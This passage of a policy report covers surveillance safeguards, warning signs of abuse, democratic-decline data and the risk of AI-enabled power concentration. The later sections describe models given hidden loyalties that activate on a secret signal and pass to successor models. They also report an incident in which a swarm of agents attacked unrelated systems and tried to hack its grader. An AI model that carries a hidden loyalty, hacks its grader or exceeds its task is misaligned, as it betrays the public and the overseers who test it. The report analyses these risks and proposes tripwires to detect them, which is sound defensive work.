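Hegseth's main argument was that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. A company that decides which lawful operations may use its software holds a power that the public cannot take away. This argument is a serious one for anyone worried about concentrated power, because a few AI companies with a veto over government would hold such power.

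The practical argument is that soldiers have to know whether a tool will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, but an officer planning the next operation might still worry. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company may turn down the military's business, but a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over its lawful uses.

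These arguments are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin said it was free to do, but they don't justify forbidding an aircraft parts maker from using Claude for its payroll. They are also stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance. A general may need an immediate answer about a drone, but analysis of a year of Americans' location data can usually wait for a lawyer to review it.

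The democratic argument also depends on elected representatives having set the limits, and they mostly haven't for data the government buys. Congress has not passed a law on these purchases, so the limit is whatever government lawyers say existing law requires.

### What "lawful" permits

Anthropic seems to have objected mainly to the use of purchased data. It agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, which a court supervises, according to a New York Times report cited by The Spokesman-Review. It would not agree to the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, which no court supervises. Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* says this data included their movements and web browsing.

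Suppose an analyst buys a year of location data from phone apps for one city. She asks a model which phones were at three or more protests and where each of those phones spends the night. The answer is a list of protesters' home addresses. Agencies say they need no warrant for data they buy, as Just Security explains, so on that view a contract for "all lawful uses" would not obviously rule out the search. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has run such a search. But the clause gives Americans no protection beyond existing law, and it would weaken automatically if the law did.

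OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The first version allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) pointed out that the word "private" left a gap for data that anyone could buy. On 2 March the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance that expressly covers commercially acquired data. The contract also bars the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies from using OpenAI's services unless they sign a new agreement.

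In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Its models run only on cloud servers, where OpenAI operates its own safety software and has staff with security clearance. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, since it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. OpenAI also says its contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits.

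On paper, this is a better limit than a promise that nobody can check. It still depends on the meaning of "intentional" and "deliberate", and Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the question of how those words apply to Americans whose data an agency collects incidentally. There is also a legal problem. If being able to withhold a function makes a supplier a supply chain risk, a company that can block a forbidden use would seem to be a greater risk than one that can only object.

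### Limiting use or changing the supplier

The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly easily. By June it had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, according to MeriTalk. Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. The terms for most of the eight companies that the Pentagon announced in May are secret. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the terms in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) and asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse data it has bought.

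A customer with many suppliers needs only one that agrees. If each of eight companies independently had an even chance of refusing, at least one would accept 255 times out of 256. Refusal works better when few companies can do the job, or when they all refuse the same thing. The appeals court's ruling makes it less likely that they will all refuse, because each company now knows what happened to the first one that refused. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

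The refusal still had some effect. OpenAI's added clause covers the same data over which Anthropic's talks had broken down, and it came three days after Hegseth's announcement, when the subject was being widely reported. OpenAI says it had always opposed mass domestic surveillance, so it may have asked for the clause anyway. The lawsuits also put emails, memos and negotiating positions on the public record. Without the refusal, few people outside the Pentagon would have known that it wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, and Warren would have had less to ask about.

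### Why some limits worked better

| System or limit | Who acted | Time taken | Were the data deleted? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British identity register | A new parliament | Nine months | Yes | A new digital identity plan 15 years later |
| EU data retention | EU judges | Eight years | The ruling did not require it | National laws, then legal exceptions |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | The city itself | Under a year | No, the city still needed its welfare files | Caseworkers chose cases again |
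| Anthropic's two exceptions | The supplier | Days | No | Other suppliers, some with limits |

Few of these were strictly tripwires, because in most cases nobody had set both the condition and the response in advance. Amsterdam's pilot came closest. The limits that worked best still shared several features that a designer could copy.

In each case outsiders could see the problem without a leak. Voters could read the identity card law, those challenging the European directive could read it, and Amsterdam had figures showing whom its model wrongly flagged. The FBI's domestic spying, by contrast, continued for decades before a burglary and the Church Committee exposed it.

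It also helped when someone other than the system's users made the decision. The British MPs who voted for repeal had no stake in the register, and the EU's judges did not need phone records to do their work. Amsterdam and the towns that ended their own Flock contracts are exceptions. They gave up their systems voluntarily, but their local politicians had to answer to residents who could object.

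The British act also stopped the system by default. The cards expired on a set day, so they would not stay valid if officials did nothing. When the EU directive was struck down, by contrast, national retention laws stayed in force until someone challenged each one. The lapse of Section 702 had the same weakness, since surveillance continued under orders that were still valid.

Deleting the data made the biggest difference to whether a withdrawn system could return. Britain kept its wartime register in 1952 and soon put it to a new use, but after the deletion in 2011, any government that wanted a population register had to start collecting again. Deletion also destroys records that somebody may legitimately need, including evidence against officials who misused them. To preserve that evidence, an independent archive could keep a sealed copy of the search logs when the personal files are destroyed.

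This list comes from a handful of cases, mostly chosen because a limit held, so it can't show how often limits with these features fail. The European case is the most informative because it had a visible problem and independent judges but lacked a firm stop and deletion, and data retention returned in several countries. That fits the idea that a firm stop and deletion matter, but retention may also have returned because many of the EU's 28 governments in 2014 wanted the data.

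The invented city with 400 number plate cameras could build in all four features. It would publish a monthly count of searches by type of crime and have an outside auditor check a sample of them. The cameras would switch off unless the auditor signed a certificate every six months, and the city would delete the stored plates within a week of a shutdown. Sooner or later the certificate would be late for a mundane reason, perhaps in the middle of a murder inquiry. The council would then want a grace period, and it would be wise to let a judge rather than the police decide whether to grant one.

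## Which early indicators came before abuse

A sign that preceded past abuses is a useful warning only if it appears before most abuses (sensitivity), is rare where no abuse follows (specificity), and comes early enough for somebody to act. As a sign of political misuse, the arrest of a protester whom police traced by camera meets the first two requirements but fails the third, because the misuse has already begun.

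An inquiry into an abuse, such as the Church Committee's, can measure only an indicator's sensitivity, meaning the share of abuses it preceded, because the inquiry has no reason to study agencies that never harassed anyone. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems. Officials justified four of them on grounds of public safety or law enforcement, and at least three followed a security crisis. Flock's cameras in American towns had the same justification and also followed a crisis, so someone who studied only Xinjiang might overrate both facts as warnings. Police used Moscow's metro system against protesters, though its stated purpose was to make paying easier.

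### Eight signs in eleven systems

The table checks eleven systems for eight possible early signs of abuse. Officials used the first five systems to punish lawful opponents or to persecute people for their descent. The other six have no known use for either purpose. This definition of abuse is broader than the report's usual one because most victims of the Dutch register and the American census had not opposed anyone.

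"Before" means the sign was present when the abuse began, and "After" means it appeared later. "Yes" means the sign was present in a system with no known abuse. A question mark means the evidence is missing or undated.

| System | Undefined targets | Secret legal interpretation | No outside approval | Safeguard rollback | Linked databases | Security agencies exempt | Oversight bodies weakened | Refusal or disclosure punished |
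|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population register | No | ? | ? | ? | After | ? | Before | ? |
| US census, 1940s | No | No | Before | Before | No | No | No | ? |
| FBI, 1936–1976 | Before | Before | Before | Before | After | Before | No | ? |
| Moscow cameras | Before | ? | Before | No | ? | After | Before | ? |
| Xinjiang platform | Before | ? | ? | ? | Before | ? | No | ? |
| Sweden's preventive powers | No | No | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No | ? |
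| US phone records, 2001–2015 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU data retention | No | No | Yes | No | No | ? | No | No |
| Singapore's TraceTogether | No | No | ? | No | No | Yes | ? | ? |
| British identity register, 2006–2010 | No | No | ? | No | Yes | ? | No | ? |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | No | No | Yes | No | ? | No | No | No |

Of the early indicators, undefined targets best distinguish the five abuses from the six other systems. They came before three of the abuses and appear in none of the other systems. One possible reason is that people in office tend to see subversion in their rivals, as Attorney General Jackson warned in 1940.

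All seven systems for which we know whether outside approval was required lacked it, so its absence can't distinguish the abused systems from the rest. Requiring a judge's approval may still prevent abuse. But most monitoring without a judge doesn't seem to lead to anything worse, so a lack of outside approval is a poor reason for alarm on its own.

Safeguard rollbacks and weakened oversight are somewhat more common before abuse, though both also appear in the American phone records programme. The privacy board meant to oversee such programmes had no members between 2008 and 2012. Both signs involve protections getting worse, so they are least useful where protections were weak to begin with. China had no independent oversight body to weaken before it built the Xinjiang platform, and Russian law had hardly any limits on facial recognition to roll back.

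Linked databases and exemptions for security agencies sometimes came too late to serve as warnings. Dutch clerks marked the municipal cards only after the occupiers ordered Jews to register. Russia exempted its police from the biometric data law in 2022, three years after they used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin.

We can conclude almost nothing about whether punishing people who refuse or disclose is an early sign of abuse. The United States charged Edward Snowden over leaks that included the phone records program, which has no known political misuse. For the systems that were abused, evidence of such punishment is missing, perhaps because punishing people tends to keep it from coming out. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is recent and well documented, but nobody knows yet what will follow it. The table omits Flock, Section 702 and the linking of American federal records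 for the same reason.

### How far eleven cases can go

Even the result for undefined targets could be due to chance. Three marks placed at random on eleven systems would all land among the five abused ones about 6 per cent of the time. But the table covers eight signs. If each had a 6 per cent chance of looking this good by luck, and the signs were independent, at least one would do so about 39 per cent of the time.

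The marks also depend on judgement. Sweden gets a "No" for undefined targets because its laws list the crimes that justify preventive monitoring. But in its bill for the 2012 act on communications data, quoted on Verfassungsblog, the government said the authorities needed to obtain information "relatively broadly and unconditionally". A stricter reader could mark Sweden "Yes", and could do the same for European data retention, which covered practically everybody. Undefined targets would then appear in three of the five abused systems and two of the six others, leaving hardly any difference between the groups.

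The abusive and harmless systems also differ in the type of government behind them. Three of the five abuses took place under a dictatorship, an authoritarian government or a foreign occupation, while all the harmless systems except Singapore's belonged to established democracies. Some signs may therefore only indicate the kind of state in which abuse is likely. Among the democracies alone, undefined targets came before one of the two abuses and appeared in none of the five harmless systems, but seven cases are far too few for any conclusion.

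The signs appeared between eight months and sixteen years before the abuse. Jackson pointed out the missing definition of "subversive" sixteen years before COINTELPRO, and Moscow's decree on identifying "target persons" in the metro came 28 months before police used the cameras against Glukhin. In the Netherlands, oversight collapsed with the German invasion, eight months before the order to register. Eight months is very little time to dismantle a national register, while a sign that persists for sixteen years leaves plenty of time but doesn't help anyone decide when to act.

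The list may also be missing a useful sign, the replacement of the person who guards the records. The Census Bureau began its own push to open its records within days of a change of director in 1941. Such a replacement may be a better warning than several of the eight signs listed, but the idea comes from these cases, so it can only be tested on other cases.

### What one sign is worth

Suppose that 5 per cent of monitoring systems end in political misuse. A sign appears in 80 per cent of those and in 30 per cent of the harmless ones, which would be a respectable performance. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 will go bad, and 40 of them show the sign. So do 285 of the 950 harmless ones. The chance that a system with the sign will go bad is therefore

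40 / (40 + 285) ≈ 12 per cent.

Finding the sign more than doubles the probability that a system will go bad, yet seven of every eight warnings are false. Only 10 of the 675 systems without the sign go bad, or about 1.5 per cent.

Requiring a second, independent sign with the same error rates would raise the probability that a flagged system is bad to about 27 per cent, because 32 bad systems and about 86 harmless ones would show both signs. But 18 of the 50 bad systems would lack at least one sign, so a watchdog that waited for both would miss more than a third of the abuses.

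In practice, warning signs are rarely independent, because one decision often produces several. Roosevelt's 1936 request to the FBI left the targets legally undefined and meant that no court would examine the evidence. An observer who treated these as two separate warnings would have counted the same decision twice.

Suppose that, among systems with the first sign, the second appears in 85 per cent of the bad ones and 60 per cent of the harmless ones. Then 34 bad systems and 171 harmless ones show both signs, and the probability that a system with both is bad is about 17 per cent, not 27. If the second sign always accompanied the first, it would add no information, and the probability would stay at 12 per cent.

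About 12 per cent of the 325 systems with the sign are heading for misuse. Auditing all 325 would reach 40 of the 50 systems heading for misuse, but closing them all would also shut down 285 harmless ones.

### Forecasting democratic decline

Nobody seems to have collected hundreds of monitoring systems and recorded how each one ended, but political scientists have done something similar for whole countries. The largest collection is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, whose latest data cover 179 countries through 2025. Specialists on each country score several hundred features of its politics, such as press censorship. Typically five or more people rate each feature, according to the V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, and a statistical model combines their ratings into indices from 0 to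 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms they depend on. The Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as "autocratizing" when small yearly falls in the electoral index add up to more than 0.1. By that rule, 44 countries were in decline in 2025 and 18 were improving. A separate Watchlist names eight countries that have fallen by at least 0.075 without reaching the threshold.

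This method detects declines carefully but not very early, because a country must lose a tenth of the whole scale before it counts. The method then backdates the start of the decline to when the falls began. The lists also change. South Korea counted as autocratizing a year earlier and is now close to counting as a democratizer. Sierra Leone and Sudan have dropped off the main list because they are now just below the threshold.

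A decline is also far from certain to end in dictatorship. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70 per cent of such declines in the present wave, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. Panzano and Tomini observe that democratic erosion has spread without an equal rise in the number of democracies that break down.

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced a V-Dem project that forecasts each country's risk of dropping to a lower category of regime, for example from liberal to electoral democracy, within two years. Three machine-learning models use over 400 variables, and the forecast averages their results. To test it fairly, the researchers trained the models only on data up to a given year, forecast the next two years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process.

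In tests from 2010 to 2019 reported on the V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* page, when a country that dropped a category was compared with one that did not, the models gave the first a higher risk about 85 per cent of the time. On average across stricter and looser settings, only 45 per cent of the models' alarms were correct, though that is far more than the 4 per cent for a forecast based only on how often such drops happen.

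The models are little help in compiling a list of signs to watch, because they are so complex that it is hard to tell which variables drive a prediction. The published forecasts are for 2022 and 2023, so they don't show whether the models would have predicted the American decline of 2025.

In an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg compared countries that declined with similar ones that did not. They used ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that classes countries as free, partly free or not free. Among countries that were free in 2013, low scores for economic opportunity most distinguished those that had slipped to partly free by 2024. Among partly free countries, a weak civil society (independent associations and campaign groups) came before decline, but low scores on elections did not. Weak rule of law and restricted debate were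 warning signs in both groups.

Bell and Greenberg also checked which scores fell after a country became less free. Civil society scores fell heavily, but economic opportunity scores changed less, so economic opportunity is more a warning sign than a result of decline. Their comparison includes countries that did not become less free, which is necessary for testing warning signs. But only 23 countries became less free in the period, and a pattern found in so few cases may not hold in the next decade. The article presents its results as correlations, which may be enough for a warning but are a weaker basis for its advice on where to spend money.

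### The dispute over expert coding

Most of these results depend on the opinions of experts, who might have become more pessimistic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked instead for facts that any qualified person should agree on, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. They reasoned that if leaders around the world were undermining democracy to stay in power, ruling parties should be losing less often.

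They found no such change. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote had if anything shrunk. Leaders were not evading term limits more often. Governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists had died because of their work.

Little and Meng suspect that expert bias explains at least part of the difference. V-Dem's model corrects for an expert who is always harsher than colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If years of headlines about dying democracy made all the experts harsher, the correction would not detect it. Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela, and that leaders may have turned to methods too subtle for their own measures to detect. In a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know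 about Democratic Backsliding*, they explain that they wanted to provoke a debate about the trend, not settle it.

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* offers some reassurance, based on Bright Line Watch's regular surveys of political scientists about American democracy. Those who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others, and neither were those who spoke out about the subject on Twitter. By the paper's own account, this does not test the hypothesis directly, because comparing members of the profession with each other would not reveal whether the whole profession had become gloomier.

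Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators share part of the sceptics' complaint. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, they defend the data but call some of the report's conclusions overstated. The world average on the liberal index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. The report's more dramatic figures often weight countries by population, so changes in the United States and India can drive them.

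The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The four investigators find that in countries that still hold elections, the quality of elections has barely changed on average, but freedom of expression and association has declined. Little and Meng mostly measured elections, so their results are compatible with that decline. These are also the freedoms that political monitoring would damage. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to the measures, explains that those based on judgement leave more room for bias, while those based on harder facts may miss kinds of erosion that are difficult to measure.

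The largest fall of 2025 was in the United States, whose score on the liberal index dropped from 0.75 to 0.57, about three times as far as the next country's. General gloom among the experts is a poor explanation, because a worldwide change of mood should have lowered many scores, and it did not. Specialists on the United States might still share a mood of their own, and the likely range for the score is 0.51 to 0.62. But some of the plainer facts support their assessment. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders that year against 49 laws, nearly all minor. The experts did not reassess elections, because V-Dem scores those only in election years.

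The same problem affects evidence on surveillance. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) describes the main international data on politics and the internet, including arrests for political content. Those data also come from expert surveys.

### Whether surveillance comes first

The little evidence available suggests that governments usually expand surveillance after they start attacking democracy, which would make a sudden expansion less valuable as an early warning. Maerz, in *How digital authoritarianism harms democracy*, reports as a first finding that online surveillance is correlated only with democratic decline that is already under way, while disinformation is correlated with the onset of decline. This fits the possibility Olvera raised that leaders who are already weakening a democracy choose to buy surveillance AI.

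The amount of monitoring is a poor guide too. A study of Facebook's transparency reports from 176 countries between 2013 and 2023 found that democracies requested users' data more than autocracies did, and that many requests were for emergencies and bypassed the normal legal channels. The University of the Philippines' *Compared to authoritarian governments, democracies request user data from Facebook* (2026) presents this as evidence that democracies are more likely to snoop. That may be too strong, since an autocracy can often get the same information without appearing in Facebook's figures, by seizing a phone or pressuring a local company. Either way, ranking countries by the number of requests would put many of the wrong ones at the top.

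If surveillance tends to follow democratic decline, then a fall in the checks on a government is a warning about the monitoring systems it already has, even if surveillance law hasn't changed. V-Dem's score for how well the American legislature constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025. An auditor who examined only a camera network's own rules would miss that drop.

### Indications and warning

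Military intelligence services use a method called indications and warning to act on uncertain signs. Analysts list in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving fuel towards the border or cancelling leave, and then watch for those things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts the method to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. It distinguishes an indicator, which would in theory signal the danger, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it is happening. For political monitoring, an undefined target group would be an indicator, and Jackson's public statement that the law had no definite standard for subversion was an indication.

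The institute also sets warning levels from 0 to 5, so that people can agree on responses before the danger grows. One criterion for level 4 is that three or more indicators appear in a single case. This rule works well if the indicators have different causes, but it will trigger too easily if one decision can produce all three.

The method has produced both false alarms and missed attacks, sometimes in the same country within months. In the spring of 1973, Israel went on alert and called up some reserves because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, but no attack came. That October, Egypt and Syria made similar preparations, and Israeli military intelligence rated war unlikely until shortly before they attacked. The earlier false alarm and Egypt's repeated exercises near the Suez Canal had made the signs less convincing. A government could similarly weaken warnings about monitoring by declaring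 so many small emergencies that nobody reacts to the next one.

A fixed list of warning signs can also prompt reports that seem to confirm a danger even when there is none. From 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was planning a nuclear attack, including lights burning late in government offices and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, described how colleagues who did not believe in the danger reported such signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. Their superiors could then read the reports as confirmation. Campaign groups whose job is to count warning signs face a milder form of the same temptation, as do agencies that count threats.

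There seems to be no published success rate for indications and warning as a whole, partly because the records are secret. Models of political instability that Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010 offer a rough civilian comparison. According to the CFA Institute, these models had error rates of 20 per cent for both false alarms and missed conflicts. If 4 per cent of countries are heading for conflict, a model with those error rates would raise about six false alarms for every correct one.

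Choosing signs more carefully might help. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a procedure for spotting major advances in AI before they affect society. Experts list the milestones that might lead to such an advance, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. They choose the milestones with many outgoing arrows as warning signs. A similar diagram for monitoring would show which signs share a cause, so that nobody counted them twice. Its accuracy would still depend on the experts' beliefs about causes.

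A list of indicators also has to be ready before people need it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that when changes come piecemeal and with apparent democratic legitimacy, even people who want to defend democracy often disagree about whether there is a threat. Once the changes are under way, each side will tend to prefer the signs that suit it. Legislators are more likely to agree that an undefined target or an empty oversight board is a warning sign before they know which party will be in office when it appears.

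## Watching for AI-enabled concentration of power

Most of the abuses described so far needed a large staff. Clerks marked the cards in the Dutch registers, FBI agents wrote the anonymous letters, and the Stasi had 91,000 full-time employees. People in such jobs can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a newspaper about it. On 9 October 1989 thousands of police and soldiers stood ready in Leipzig to stop about 70,000 demonstrators, but the officials in charge let the march go ahead. A ruler who could replace those people with software would no longer need their cooperation.

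### Seizing power with a small staff

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people, or even one, could take over a state with the help of advanced AI. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems trained to obey him personally. A company executive or a foreign spy could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it worked normally until it had an opportunity to advance that person's interests. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

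These methods are more dangerous in combination. A hidden loyalty would do little harm in a translation program, but in the software that runs an army's drones it could decide who governs. AI increasingly helps build its successors, so a loyalty that testers miss in one model could pass to the next. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's overview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that plotters could gain control of military systems by hacking them. They might not need many, because in several past coups a few battalions succeeded by persuading other forces not to intervene.

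Hadshar acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups, but that record comes from a time when large undertakings required many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, though most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. So secrecy could weaken the check of needing many willing people long before AI.

### Losing influence without a coup

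*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. States look after their people partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. This gives people some influence even in dictatorships, which still need guards and clerks. If AI did most of the work, AI companies would pay most of the tax and software would do much of the policing. A government could then neglect its citizens and lose little by it.

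The paper compares such a government to those that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Norway fits this comparison poorly, since it earns a great deal from oil and is still among the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its workers heavily. Strong institutions may therefore survive a windfall, but Norway's case doesn't show whether they would survive once a state no longer needed its workers.

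If the state shared out the profits from AI, it would protect people's incomes but could leave them with even less influence, because they would depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### What counts as extreme

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for an extreme case: AI helps one actor or a small group gain power, they use it to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with enormous profits would not qualify if voters could still tax and regulate it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for a loss of influence with no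 realistic way back. They caution that handing decisions to machines is not enough to meet this definition, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the machines.

These definitions help researchers decide which scenarios matter most, but they cannot serve as tripwires, because they are met only once nobody can reverse the concentration of power. Observers need to watch for earlier losses, such as when a government can no longer change its AI supplier or a legislature can no longer find out what an agency's software does.

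Market share is easier to measure. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the value of AI chips sold in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Such concentration is a reason to watch these companies, but weak evidence of political control while they compete with one another and governments can regulate them.

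### Whether people would let it happen

The main sceptical reply is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as the rich buying political influence, but not the strikes, laws and changes of attitude that could stop it. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

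Withdrawn systems, such as the number plate cameras that some American towns gave up, support Jedlička's argument. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that AI would weaken it. An employer loses little from a strike if software can do the strikers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a state could predict and shut down unrest before it mattered, since AI is much better at finding known opponents than unknown ones. Much therefore depends on whether people object while the state still needs them.

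Fear of AI could also concentrate power before the technology does. Jedlička expects some of the most serious disruption to come from people's reactions to what they think is approaching. In a scenario Hadshar invented, the American government fears that China will overtake it and puts all the country's AI development under one secret council, which company executives gradually come to dominate. Anyone who warns of an emergency should therefore be careful about which powers the warning might justify.

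Hadshar also describes forces that could spread power more widely. Competition could give ordinary customers access to very capable models, and AI could make government more transparent. Experts disagree about which dangers matter most. Only a few dozen people work specifically on reducing the risk that AI will concentrate power.

### Which surveillance lessons carry over

A smaller staff could make abuse easier to hide, because fewer people would know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the abuse in any year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone will expose it within a year. If only 20 know, the chance is 2 per cent, and less than 10 per cent even over five years.

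Real staff are less independent than this, because colleagues share loyalties and fears. It took a burglary to expose COINTELPRO, and a new director was enough to end the Census Bureau's resistance to opening its records. So staff were a weaker check than many warnings about AI assume, though Edward Snowden's leak shows that one employee can sometimes be an effective check.

Thousands of copies of one model may provide even less of a check than loyal colleagues. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody had ordered the attack, so it was not a power grab, but it suggests that more agents do not necessarily bring more independent judgement. Uniformity could also be a protection,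 because if developers reliably trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse, whereas no general can guarantee that every soldier would.

Speed is another difference. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a model's abilities doubled every four months, yearly reviewers would face a system eight times as capable as the one they last approved. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards can have a margin to spare, so faster growth in capability does not prove that control has failed. But reviewers would not know how much margin remained until the next review.

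Courts can act quickly, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. But Anthropic knew at once that it had been harmed and could afford lawyers, whereas people in a secret database usually don't know they are in it. Reviews of AI should therefore take place after events such as the introduction of a new model or data source, as well as on a regular schedule.

Other lessons apply to AI with little adjustment. An undefined purpose is as worrying in an AI contract as it was in Roosevelt's request to the FBI, and an oversight board without members cannot review either one. Deletion is a less useful safeguard for AI. Britain could shred the drives that held its identity register, but an advanced AI model's files are small enough to copy onto a few drives, so nobody can be sure of destroying every copy.

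### Five things to watch

Anyone preparing to use AI to seize power would probably leave traces in ordinary records. The tripwires below are proposals, and most would need a law giving checkers access to those records.

| What to watch | Source of information | Who could check | Possible tripwire | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the strongest models | Companies' access records | Evaluators inside the company | Thirty days of internal use without an outside test | Internal use stops until the test is complete |
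| What governments buy, and for what use | Contracts and payment records | State auditors and a legislative committee | No stated use, or terms withheld from the committee | Payments stop |
| Whether a model obeys a person over the law | Training records and test results | Two independent testing teams | The model carries out an unlawful order in a test | The agency removes it from work involving force or personal records |
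| Which posts with power to refuse have gone to software | Staffing plans and approval records | Auditors, courts and staff unions | Software starts approving force, arrests or searches without a vote in the legislature | Human approval resumes |
| Who keeps the logs | A copy outside the agency | An independent archive | An unexplained gap of more than a day | The system accepts no new requests until a judge has heard the explanation |

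A list of the people who can run a model without its usual restrictions is more useful than a tripwire that reacts to any gap in access between insiders and the public. Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, so that tripwire would go off constantly. The list may be short enough for an evaluator to ask why each person is on it.

If an AI purchase contract allows "any lawful use", an auditor has no stated purpose to check the actual use against, though the clause is not evidence that anyone plans a coup. Most of the Pentagon's current AI contracts are secret, which is sometimes reasonable for weapons. A legislative committee with security clearance could read them without publishing them.

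Testers could check a model's loyalties by telling it that the president has lost a vote and wants it to lock opposition legislators out of their email. They could then repeat the test with other names and parties, since a model loyal to one politician might refuse everyone else. A hidden loyalty is much harder to find if it appears only after a secret signal. If the signal is an eight-digit number, for example, testers who try a million different numbers have a 1 per cent chance of hitting it, so they would also need to examine how the company trained the model. Even a model that always obeys the law would give little protection against a government that can rewrite the law.

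An agency could keep an official as a symbolic safeguard who approves whatever the software recommends. Auditors can look for this in the approval records. If an official has usually refused 2 per cent of requests, the chance of approving 300 in a row would be only about 0.2 per cent if the refusal rate had not changed. The requests may have improved, but the auditor would have a reason to read some of them.

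An agency that holds the only copy of its log can edit or destroy it, as the FBI's "Do Not File" procedure allowed. Software can send each entry to an outside archive as it happens, and the agency would then need the archive's help to remove an entry. The entries must also give a specific reason for each search, because thousands of searches marked only "investigation" would be of little use to a reviewer.

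All five signs would produce false alarms, so most of the responses are pauses that somebody can quickly end, though the agency should not be able to end its own pause.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest slower measures, including AI's share of the economy, its role in courts and security services, and the complexity of legislation. Legislative complexity is a poor guide because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. The share of government revenue that comes from a few AI companies might be better, because it bears directly on whether the state still needs its citizens. Nobody knows what share would be dangerous, though, so this measure could start a debate but not trigger a fixed response.

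### The watch as a monitoring power

Someone has to collect this information, and that monitoring could drift in the same way as the powers it is meant to guard against. An evaluator with an employee's access to an AI company might be able to read staff messages, customers' secrets and perhaps users' conversations. A government that licensed the evaluators could later ask them to pass on some of what they read.

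Watching powerful institutions does less harm than watching whole populations. It covers thousands of people instead of hundreds of millions, and most of them chose jobs in which they expect some supervision. It requires knowing what they did with a model or a budget, but not how they vote. A company wrongly accused by an inspector can also hire lawyers and talk to journalists, while a person wrongly reported to the police by a chatbot company may not know how to object.

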